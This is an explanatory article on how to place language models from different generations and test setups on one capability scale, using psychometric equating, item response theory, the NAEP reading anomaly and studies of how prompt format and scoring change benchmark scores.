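# Putting AI models from different generations and test setups on one capability scale to date when thresholds were crossed

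## Why benchmark scores do not by themselves show when a capability arrived

In AI testing, linking is any method that relates scores on one test to scores on another. Researchers use it to compare language models of different generations, which developers have mostly tested on different material, and to estimate when the best available model first reached a given level of ability. Much of the method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who took different exams.

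Scores published for different generations of models can come from different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a table of seven academic tests, on which GPT-4's scores included 92.0% on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), 95.3% on HellaSwag (common sense about everyday events) and 86.4% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). None of the seven appears in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model. That announcement reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must navigate unfamiliar environments. GPT-4 would have scored at or near 0% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Even its successor GPT-4o scored 0%, to the nearest whole number, on the easier tiers, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results.

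Suppose someone asks when AI models became able to do contest mathematics set for strong secondary-school pupils. Such problems are far harder than GSM8K and far easier than FrontierMath, and neither document gives both models' scores on a test at that level. Epoch's data partly fill the gap with the OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics contest. GPT-4 scored 1% on it, o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, scored 47%, and o1, released on 17 December 2024, scored 73%. So models crossed 50% at some point in those three months, or on 17 December if only released models count. That date depends on the choice of test, the choice of 50% as the threshold, and how Epoch ran the models.

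### The terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as GSM8K or the mock contest. It is an *indicator task* when someone treats its score as a sign of a wider capability, for example by taking 50% on the mock contest to mean that a model "can do contest mathematics".

The *evaluation setup* is everything around the model in a test: the prompt, the scoring method, the tools, the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model may use, and the company that hosts it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) calls much of this "operational context" but treats prompts and scoring separately. OpenAI changed the setup from test to test when it evaluated GPT-4. It put ten worked examples in the prompt for HellaSwag, five for GSM8K and none for HumanEval, a programming test. For GSM8K it also had the model reason step by step. The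 *scaffold*, or harness, is the software in the setup that gives a model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. For example, *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests from users of a scientific AI service, using the same stock scaffold for every model, with a command line, file editing and web search.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 text benchmarks. The paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models also score alike but well below the maximum, so a better model could still pull ahead. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided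 by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that noise could account for the whole gap.

The value of the index can depend heavily on how a benchmark's questions are counted. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the calculation. For a hypothetical benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 91%, the square root is 20 and the index is 0.78, which falls in their "high" band. If all 400 questions are counted, the index is 0.007, or "very low". On their real data, the same change left the order of the 60 benchmarks largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

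Saturation matters more when no harder test is ready. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) assumes that models improve faster than anyone can build and validate new benchmarks. It poses the problem of estimating a new model's capability from transcripts of its work on a saturated test, using older models of known capability for reference.

An *anchor* is a task, benchmark or model that links the scales of two sets of results, either because both sets include it or because the analyst holds it fixed. GPT-4 is an anchor between GSM8K and the mock contest, because Epoch has its score on both, but it is a poor one. As Epoch AI points out in its account of the method, a very bad model and an extremely bad model both get 0%, and two excellent models both get 100%. Only scores in the middle carry much information. Five model versions in Epoch's table have scores on both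 tests, and all five have at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the contest. These scores show that the contest is harder but are almost useless for working out how much harder. No model in the table has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so those two can only be linked through other tests.

A *capability score* is a model's estimated position on a common scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch fits to results from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 about 150. A *threshold date* is the estimated date when the best available model first reached a given level on a scale, such as 17 December 2024 for 50% on the mock contest.

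### Order, distance and date

People often confuse three separate questions: which of two models is better, how far apart they are, and when models first reached a given level of capability.

The order of models is the easiest thing to establish from benchmark scores. If two models took the same test under similar conditions and neither scored near the maximum or minimum, the one with the higher score is better on that test, apart from noise, whatever the units. Order also holds up fairly well when the data are poor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid part of a table of benchmark results, predicted the missing scores from the rest, and compared the predicted order of pairs of models with their actual order. The predictions were right for 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart and 88.0% of pairs at least two points apart. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024), a study of language tests,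 varied the mix of test questions and found that rankings changed, but less than absolute scores did.

Percentage points are not a consistent measure of the distance between two models, because a point can represent a different amount of capability at different parts of the scale. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, a gap of 21.5 points. On a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%, a gap of 33.5 points. The first gap is probably too small because Astra could not score above 100%, and the second may be too small because Sol's score was close to 0%.

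A fitted scale gets around a benchmark's ceiling and floor by assuming a shape for the curve that relates capability to score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, notes that the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary and sets both by holding one old benchmark, WinoGrande, fixed. Ratios of distances do not depend on that choice, so the paper can report that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The ratios do depend on the assumed curve and on the assumption that a single number can describe a model.

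Dating when a threshold was crossed is usually harder still. If the threshold is "better than GPT-4", a ranking of models and their release dates are enough. If it is a score on a specific test that every leading model took in the same way, the date can be read from the results. But dating a threshold for an underlying ability on a common scale requires stronger assumptions than any other use of linked scores. The threshold must stay fixed as models and tests change, each model must be placed correctly relative to the threshold and not just to other models, and the data must include the best model from each period.

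K-Bench shows that judges can broadly agree on how models rank but disagree on whether any has crossed a threshold. Three language models scored 1,602 runs from nine models on a scale where 8 out of 10 means work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. The judges produced similar rankings, but the number of models that reached 8 was zero, one or two depending on the judge, so the choice of judge determines whether the threshold has already been crossed. The study comes from K-Dense, the company that runs the service, and has no human baseline for checking what should count as an 8. The ranking was also least reliable at the top, which matters most for dating a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

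### A test score, an ability, and two calendars

Scoring 50% on the OTIS Mock AIME and being able to do contest mathematics are different thresholds, and models may have reached them at different times. GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 50% on ExploitBench, but even Astra scores below 50% on the version with recent vulnerabilities. OpenAI built that version because exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the first result. It may have, but the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, in which case neither score is the true measure of the capability.

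The US standards institute NIST makes a related distinction in its report AI 800-3 between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and "generalized accuracy", the accuracy to expect over the wider pool of similar questions. NIST estimated generalized accuracy for 22 models on three benchmarks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it warns that the two measures can differ and need separate calculations. Generalized accuracy still concerns questions of the same kind, whereas *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) aims for ability profiles that do not depend on which questions a benchmark contains. The less a capability level is tied to a particular test, the more interesting it is, but the harder it is to check when a model reached it.

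A benchmark score can be dated to the model's release or to the test itself. Epoch's table dates GPT-4's 1% on the mock contest to 14 March 2023, the day the model was released, although the test must have come later because the contest problems are from 2024 and 2025. The release date is normally the right one for dating a threshold, since testing a model does not make it more capable. It is too late a date if the question is when a laboratory first had the capability in-house. It can also be too early, because later testers may use better prompts and scaffolds than anyone had at release.

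Many older models are never retested. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, places models on a common scale and finds that its estimates are most precise for frontier models, because laboratories and leaderboards run them on more benchmarks. The estimates are least precise for older models with few test results. This makes it harder to date when an older capability threshold was crossed, because the models that crossed it are among those older models.

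### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is that different models were tested in different setups. In Epoch's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on the mock contest with no reasoning budget listed and 78% with a budget of 32,000 tokens, so the same model falls below a 50% threshold in one run and above it in the other. The footnotes to OpenAI's Astra tables list smaller differences. Scores are the maximum at any level of effort, the Claude figures on one design benchmark reflect three changes to the test, and Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own scaffold with two settings changed. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that models on that benchmark do not all have the same configuration, and that features such as persistent memory can change the result. Ho and colleagues could keep the setup consistent for the tests that Epoch ran itself,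 but not for the results it collected from elsewhere. As late as January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

A benchmark can also measure something different in newer models. Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from September 2024, both score about 117 on the ECI, but the older model scores 70% on GSM8K and the newer one 89%. We would expect closer scores if GSM8K measured the same thing in both. Newer models may have trained on more material that resembles school mathematics problems, in which case 89% in 2024 is a weaker sign of general ability than it would have been in 2023. This comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers only one pair of models and the Qwen model specializes in coding. But the suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI states that it included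 part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data.

The last obstacle is that different developers' models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with the scores their scale predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation, which seems fair because the two benchmarks were picked for their poor fit to the scale. When the lead passes from one developer to another, a scale based mostly on coding tests and one based mostly on image tests can date the same threshold to different months.

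### Who needs the dates

Forecasters need dated capability levels to fit a trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and extend the trend line to October 2028. Placing an older model too high or too low on the scale changes the slope of that line, and so changes the forecast.

Developers have tied safety measures to capability levels. OpenAI announced that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, and therefore needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's published evidence combines benchmark scores with expert-led assessments, in which Astra, run without production safeguards, broke into hardened browsers through previously unknown vulnerabilities. Whether safeguards came in time depends on when the capability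 arrived, and an announcement gives only the latest possible date for its arrival.

Regulators need to rank models by capability and, which is harder, to determine when a model reached a fixed level. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, treats evaluations as integral to a model's whole life. Its chairs, in a statement published among the *AI Act Documents*, describe the obligations as applying to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. "Most advanced" is a relative term, so the group of models it covers changes as models improve. A rule that takes effect once a model can do a particular dangerous thing requires a fixed threshold and a way to determine when a model reached it.

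## What the theory of test linking requires

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces equating to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test the US Army used in the First World War. The test had several versions to prevent cheating. Its designers assigned questions to versions at random, compared the versions' difficulty, and treated scores on those of similar difficulty as interchangeable.

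*Equating* is the strictest kind of linking. It corrects for unintended differences in difficulty between versions of a test that share one plan and one set of testing conditions. Afterwards, a score on one version can replace a score on the other for any purpose. The simplest method matches averages and spreads. If version X has mean μ_X and standard deviation σ_X in some group of takers, and version Y has μ_Y and σ_Y, then a score x on X converts to

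y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X).

Suppose X has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Y has a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 12. A score of 60 on X is one standard deviation above average, so it converts to 68 on Y, and 68 on Y converts back to 60 on X.

Predicting Y from X is different from linking the two tests. A regression multiplies the second term by the correlation between the tests, which pulls predictions towards the mean. With a correlation of 0.8, a 60 on X predicts 65.6 on Y, but a 65.6 on Y predicts only 56.4 on X. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted hidden benchmark results from visible ones. Accurate predictions are useful, but they do not put two tests on a common scale.

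### The requirements for equating

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) works within a tradition that sets five requirements for equating two tests. The tests must measure the same construct (the same underlying knowledge or ability) and be equally reliable. The conversion must be symmetric, so that converting a score from test X to test Y and back returns the original score. Test takers at every level of ability must have no reason to prefer one test to the other (the equity requirement). The conversion must also be the same for every population of test takers. Moses adds a requirement of equal measurement conditions, and wants reliability to be high as well as equal.

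Real tests do not meet these requirements perfectly. Strict equity requires that equally able test takers have the same full distribution of scores on both tests. Only nearly identical tests can achieve that, and they hardly need equating. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critique of the five requirements, regards equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement and notes that the psychometrician Frederic Lord left it out of his own list.

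Different AI benchmarks clearly fail four of the six requirements. They often measure different constructs. GSM8K tests school mathematics and FrontierMath tests research mathematics, and no statistical adjustment can turn them into two versions of one test. Even tests that look alike can differ. When Virginia switched school tests in 1997, 596 pupils took both the old and the new 8th-grade mathematics test. Their scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.81, which the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) treats as high but still a sign of substantive differences.

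Benchmarks also differ in reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, chance produces a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a 45-question test and 1.6 on a 1,000-question test. Saturation also lowers reliability, because it compresses the real differences between the best models into a few points.

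Unequal reliability undermines equity because a weak pupil who can choose between two versions of a test is better off with the less reliable one, where a lucky high score is more likely. AI developers have a more direct choice, since they decide which benchmark results to publish. California once considered letting school districts choose among several linked commercial tests, with financial rewards for schools that scored well. Critics feared that districts would pick the test closest to their curriculum, and many experts doubted that the tests could be linked satisfactorily. The state eventually chose a single test.

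Testing conditions are equal when the instructions, layout, timing, scoring and permitted aids are the same, along with factors the tester can't control, such as the stakes and how test takers prepared. OpenAI used different prompt formats for different GPT-4 tests, and every developer prepares its models differently.

An analyst can satisfy symmetry by choosing a symmetric formula, but must check with data whether a link holds in every population. Dorans and Holland measure failures of this second requirement in two ways, both root-mean-square differences between the links for different subgroups. One such failure occurred in North Carolina, where researchers gave 2,824 pupils from 99 schools questions from both the state mathematics test and the national one. The resulting link predicted statewide results with modest error, but it needed separate corrections of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations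 for different ethnic groups, so it was unsuitable for individual pupils. A link between benchmarks could likewise get the general trend right and still misplace one developer's models.

So AI benchmarks can only have a weaker kind of link. The National Research Council uses *calibration* for linking tests that cover the same domain but differ in length, difficulty or reliability. One example, placing tests for different school grades on one scale, is the closest match to linking benchmarks for successive generations of models. The usual method still assumes that all the questions assess the same material, and it needs many questions and a large, representative group of test takers. The council calls linking different tests given to different groups *moderation*, which supports only very general comparisons. Most benchmark links fall somewhere between calibration and moderation, so assigning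 each one to a single category would be needlessly precise.

### Who takes which test

The evidence for a link depends on which people took which tests. In a *single-group* design, the same people take both tests. This design needs the fewest test takers and shows how closely scores on the two tests correlate, but fatigue or practice can affect scores on the second test. Examiners can measure that effect by having some people take the tests in reverse order.

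In an *equivalent-groups* design, each person takes one test, chosen at random. In practice, examiners often hand out the versions alternately. The groups then have about the same ability, so a difference in their scores reflects a difference between the tests.

In an *anchor* design, two groups take different tests but also answer a common set of questions. Their results on the common questions show how far the groups differ in ability. The analyst must still make assumptions about how each group would have done on the test it did not take, and the common questions must be representative of both tests.

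AI data mostly resemble the anchor design. Older models took older benchmarks, newer models take newer ones, and some models or benchmarks overlap. Where one organisation runs the same models on several benchmarks, its results also partly follow a single-group design. That design suits models better than pupils, because a model that starts each run afresh does not get tired or learn from the previous test. An equivalent-groups design is hardly feasible, because there are too few models for two random halves to match in ability.

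The biggest difference between linking tests in education and linking AI benchmarks is the number of test-takers. In the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, the US Office of Education paid $1 million to link eight reading tests. Pupils took two tests each, in 21 groups of about 5,000. By comparison, Epoch's table has five model versions with scores on both GSM8K and the mock mathematics contest. The Anchor Test Study's links were reasonably accurate, but they differed between racial groups and were obsolete by the time the study came out because the tests had changed.

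### The logistic models

Item response theory explains test results by the taker's ability and each question's difficulty. It can combine results from takers who never sat the same test, as long as something connects them.

Let θ be a taker's ability and b a task's difficulty, both positions on one line. On each attempt, luck adds a random amount ε to the taker's ability, and the taker succeeds if θ + ε is greater than b. The chance of success is therefore the chance that ε is greater than b − θ. Now assume that ε has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, for which the chance of a value below x is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The curve is symmetric around zero, so the chance that ε is above b − θ equals the chance that it is below θ − b:

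P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. A taker whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Rearranging gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is −1.39 for a success rate of 20%, 0 for 50% and 1.39 for 80%. When two takers attempt the same task, b cancels out and their log-odds differ by the difference in their abilities. The gap in log-odds between them should therefore be the same on an easy task as on a hard one, which is why the model can link tests of different difficulty.

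The two-parameter model lets luck matter more on some tasks than on others. If the random amount on a task is ε/a, the same steps lead to

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The parameter a is the slope, and the higher it is, the faster the chance of success on a task changes with ability. Near the difficulty b, that chance rises by about a/4 per unit of ability.

Evaluators can also apply the curve to a whole benchmark, as Epoch does, by replacing P with the model's score on the benchmark, but this is an approximation. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark have difficulty −2 and the other half 2, all with slope 1. Models with abilities 0, 2 and 4 would score 50%, 74% and 94%. A single curve would have to be centred on 0 to match the first score, but it would then need a slope of 0.53 to match the second and 0.68 to match the third, so no single logistic curve fits all three.

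### Why an anchor is necessary

The two-parameter model's predicted scores depend on ability θ and difficulty b only through the product a(θ − b), where a is the slope. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves that product unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Because the predicted scores stay the same in both cases, test results cannot determine (in statistical terms, *identify*) the scale's origin or unit.

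The analyst fixes the scale's origin and unit by convention, using an anchor. Once one benchmark's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1, the scale can no longer be shifted or stretched. Ho and colleagues do this with WinoGrande. In the one-parameter model all slopes are already 1, so the analyst only has to fix the origin. The National Research Council compares test scales to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which also have arbitrary zeros and units. But the conversion between temperature scales is exact, so 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit, whereas a link between tests is an estimate.

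If the results fall into two sets with no model or benchmark in common, one anchor does not fix the distance between the sets. An analyst could shift every position in one set by the same amount without changing any predicted score. Scores of 0% and 100% don't help connect the sets, because their log-odds are infinite.

An anchor does not settle the choice of scale. If ability is written as s = e^θ and difficulty as d = e^b, the one-parameter model becomes P = s/(s + d). Its predictions are identical, but adding one unit to θ now multiplies s by 2.72. The order of the models and the first model to pass a given level stay the same, but the distances between models change and a straight trend line becomes curved. Moses quotes a 1968 textbook in which Lord and Novick treat such scales as having equal intervals, while admitting that the measurements support an order at best. They justify this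 by the usefulness of the resulting scale, and a claim that models gain "one unit a year" depends on the same justification.

### A chain of three models

Suppose an old model O took only benchmark A, a new model N took only a hard benchmark H, and a model M took both. All slopes are 1, and A is the anchor, with difficulty 0. The last column shows the positions if M's score on A rises from 60% to 70%.

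| | Result | Calculation | Position | After M's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 20% on A | ln(0.2/0.8) | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| M | 60% on A | ln(0.6/0.4) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| H | M scores 20% | 0.41 − ln(0.2/0.8) | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| N | 70% on H | 1.79 + ln(0.7/0.3) | 2.64 | 3.08 |

The rise could come from a new scoring rule that accepts more answer formats. M moves up the scale by 0.44, but it still scores 20% on H, so H now appears 0.44 harder. N then moves up by 0.44 as well, although no one has retested it. If the frontier gains one unit a year, this shift equals about five months of progress, and it takes N past a threshold of 3.0 that it had previously missed.

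The distance between O and N changed because the new rule affected M's score but not O's. If the tester had rescored O too, and its log-odds had risen by the same 0.44 (from 20% to 28%), all the positions would have moved together and the distance from O to N would have stayed at 4.03. A threshold defined by performance under the old rule would also have to move up by 0.44.

Sampling error also accumulates along the chain. On a test with n questions of equal difficulty, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). With 100 questions per test, it is 0.20 for M on A, 0.25 for M on H and 0.22 for N on H. N's position depends on all three results, so its standard error is 0.39, almost twice M's. Scoring more models on both benchmarks would reduce the error from the link.

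The assumed slope can matter even more. If H has a slope of 0.5, the original scores put H at 3.18 and N at 4.87. Estimating the slope requires at least two models of different ability with usable scores on both tests, so M's results alone are not enough. The slope of H relative to A is the difference between the models' log-odds on H divided by the difference on A.

### When a task works differently for different groups

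The chain also assumes *measurement invariance*, which means that equally able takers have the same chance of each score on a task, whichever group they belong to. A task that violates this has *differential item functioning*, or DIF. A difference in the groups' average scores is not enough to show DIF, because one group may be more able. DIF can favour one group about equally at all levels of ability, or the advantage can change with ability and even reverse.

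*Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* (Kolen) describes a question about acid rain that became easier over four science assessments between 1978 and 1988. The assessments were part of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which surveys what American pupils know. The question probably became easier because acid rain was in the news more, not because pupils had become better at science. A benchmark question could become easier for later models in the same way if discussions of it enter their training data.

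The Mantel–Haenszel procedure is a standard test for DIF. The analyst sorts takers into bands by total score, so that each band contains takers of similar ability, and then compares the groups within each band. Here are invented results on one task for 100 older and 100 newer models:

| Total score | Older models: right / wrong | Newer models: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 20 / 30 | 30 / 20 |
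| Higher band | 35 / 15 | 42 / 8 |

In each band, the newer models' odds of success are 2.25 times those of the older models. To combine the bands, the procedure takes the number of newer models that were right in each band, multiplies it by the number of older models that were wrong, divides by the number of models in the band, and adds the results. It then divides this sum by the corresponding sum for newer models that were wrong and older models that were right. The ratio is (9 + 6.3)/(4 + 2.8) = 2.25, where 1 would mean no DIF. On the one-parameter scale, the task is easier for newer models by the logarithm of this ratio, 0.81.

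The accompanying chi-square statistic is 5.9, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With half as many models and the same proportions, it would be about 2.6, and the test would not detect the difference. This is a problem for AI because comparisons often involve few models.

The test also cannot detect a change that affects every task equally. If every task became 0.81 easier for newer models, their total scores would rise and no single task would stand out. The one-parameter model makes the same predictions for this as for a real 0.81 gain in ability. An analyst would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as results on new questions that the AI models could not have seen.

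Whole tests can drift as well. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on state tests rose somewhat more than scores on NAEP. The National Research Council suggests that teaching shifted toward the state tests, which, unlike NAEP, had consequences for schools. The state tests became easier for each new cohort, so an old link would place later pupils too high on the NAEP scale.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

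The best-known failure of a link over time concerns NAEP's reading results. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that results had dropped substantially since the previous assessment among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. It ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Changes to the assessment itself remained a possible cause, but the existing data were not enough to measure their effect.

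The Education Department appointed a 15-member panel to investigate. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), the panel found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had more background questions. Scores were also much more spread out in 1986, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds was unusually high, because stricter graduation requirements might have led more weak pupils to drop out before the test.

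One panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics. Edward Haertel, who chaired the panel, answered that curricula do not change that fast. This argument would be much weaker for AI models, which can improve greatly in two years, so a false jump in their scores would attract less suspicion.

NAEP then ran a *bridge* study, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to a sample of pupils in 1988 (Education Week, 1988). A bridge follows the logic of the equivalent-groups design. If chance decides which pupils get which version, a difference between the two groups' average scores measures the effect of the version. The analyst can then subtract this effect from the apparent change over time.

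*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presents the analysis. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the researchers concluded that the steep declines probably arose because the 1986 test put questions from 1984 in a different context. The analysis still showed a slight decline at all three ages from 1984 to 1986 and a recovery by 1988, which the researchers did not fully understand. NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trend report.

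No single change explained the anomaly. The National Research Council describes a number of very small effects that together made a substantial difference. Small differences between AI evaluation setups could add up in the same way, even if each looks harmless on its own. Item response models assume that the chance of success depends only on ability and the question's parameters, not on the surrounding questions or the time available. NAEP's *Context Effects* identifies this as the assumption that failed. Violations that hardly affect a single assessment can still distort the measurement of small changes between assessments.

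Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP had already split after its 1986 assessment into a main assessment, which could adapt to new ideas about teaching, and a separate long-term assessment, which kept the same booklets and procedures. When NAEP modified the long-term assessment in 2004, it ran the old version alongside the new one, as its *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes. AI evaluators can also keep an old benchmark unchanged, but once it saturates, it provides little information about the newest models.

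### What a valid link predicts

A valid link has consequences that evaluators can check:

| Prediction | Test |
|---|---|
| A model's position predicts its score on benchmarks that played no part in placing it. | Hide some scores, or run missing tests, and compare the results with the predictions. |
| Different overlapping models and benchmarks give the same distances, apart from chance. | Remove each one in turn and estimate the link again. |
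| Every developer's models and every generation give the same link. | Estimate the link separately for each group and measure the differences. |
| Equally able models have the same chance on a task, whatever their group. | Apply the Mantel–Haenszel procedure or another test for DIF. |
| A new setup leaves positions unchanged, or moves all models equally. | Run the same models in the old and new setups, as in a bridge study. |
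| The link continues to hold for later models. | Estimate it from models released before a cutoff date and predict the scores of later ones. |

Some of these tests are more informative than others. In the chain above, the original positions predict that N would score 93% on A, and the positions after the change to M's score predict 96%. A 100-question test could not reliably distinguish between these scores, so running N on A would be a poor way to find the error.

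A better check would be to run O and M on a second easy benchmark, using the same setup for both. Suppose other models' results put its difficulty at −0.5. O should then score 29%. M should score 71% if its original position relative to O was correct, and 79% if the higher position is correct. With several hundred questions, the result could show which position is correct, and therefore whether N belongs at 2.64 or 3.08.

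## Experiments that keep the model and change the test setup

When a researcher gives one model the same tasks under two setups, any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the setup. Researchers have varied the prompt layout, the scoring method, the scaffold and the company that hosts the model. For linking scores across setups, the size of the difference matters less than whether it is the same for every model. An analyst can correct for a setup that lowers every model's score by the same amount, but no common correction works if the setup helps one model and hurts another.

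### Prompt format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions and worked examples the same and changed only the layout of the prompt: separators, spacing, capital letters, and whether letters or Roman numerals label the options. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect remained with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

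The gap between the best and worst of ten formats is larger than the usual difference between two of them. If format effects are roughly normally distributed, a 7.5-point gap means that two formats picked at random differ by a little under 3 points on average.

The ranking of the models changed too. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the result reversed by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same format does not make the comparison neutral. Developers did not even use the same format. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized them for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, citing Google's figure for Gemini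 Ultra as an example.

The evidence for newer models is mixed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond, 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each library words the prompt differently, and their default temperatures (how random the model's word choices are) range from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

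Epoch does not consider these differences statistically significant, and it saw variation of the same size when it repeated a single setup. That is plausible, because the standard error of one run is about 3 points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeats the range without this caveat, which makes the range look like a proven effect of the configuration.

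Epoch concludes that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the prompts of widely used benchmarks without changing their meaning and tested frontier and open-weight models. Scores still varied with the prompt at every model scale and reasoning setting, and some changes affected the models' ranking. The two findings are compatible because Epoch's experiment covers one model on one benchmark, and 198 questions are too few to detect an effect of 2 or 3 points.

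### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code. Three programs ran the same questions with slightly different prompts and, more importantly, scored the answers differently:

- The original program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and ignored everything else the model might have written.
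- HELM, Stanford's evaluation library, required the model to produce the right letter. A model that was more likely to write some other word got no credit.
- The Harness, a library from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each a letter followed by its text.

The table gives scores for five of the eight models Hugging Face tested. In the first two programs, the other three scored within 3 points of the 25% expected from guessing, so their order means little.

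| Model | Original | HELM | Harness | Change in log-odds, original to Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% | −0.61 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% | −0.51 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% | −0.12 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% | −0.38 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% | −0.04 |

The original program and HELM agree to within 1.3 points and rank the five models identically. The Harness puts Falcon-40B first instead of third.

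Suppose a new setup changes the log-odds of model m by c + d_m, where c is the same for every model and d_m is particular to model m. An analyst can estimate c by running some models in both setups, as in a bridge study, and then subtract it from every model's log-odds in the new setup. This treats the new setup as a harder or easier version of the test. But the analyst can learn d_m only by running model m itself in both setups.

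Among the four LLaMA models, the better the model, the more it lost, as if the Harness had about half the slope of the original. The two-parameter model can allow for that. Falcon-40B does not fit the pattern. It scored almost 9 points higher in the Harness than the 44% predicted by a straight line through the LLaMA models' log-odds.

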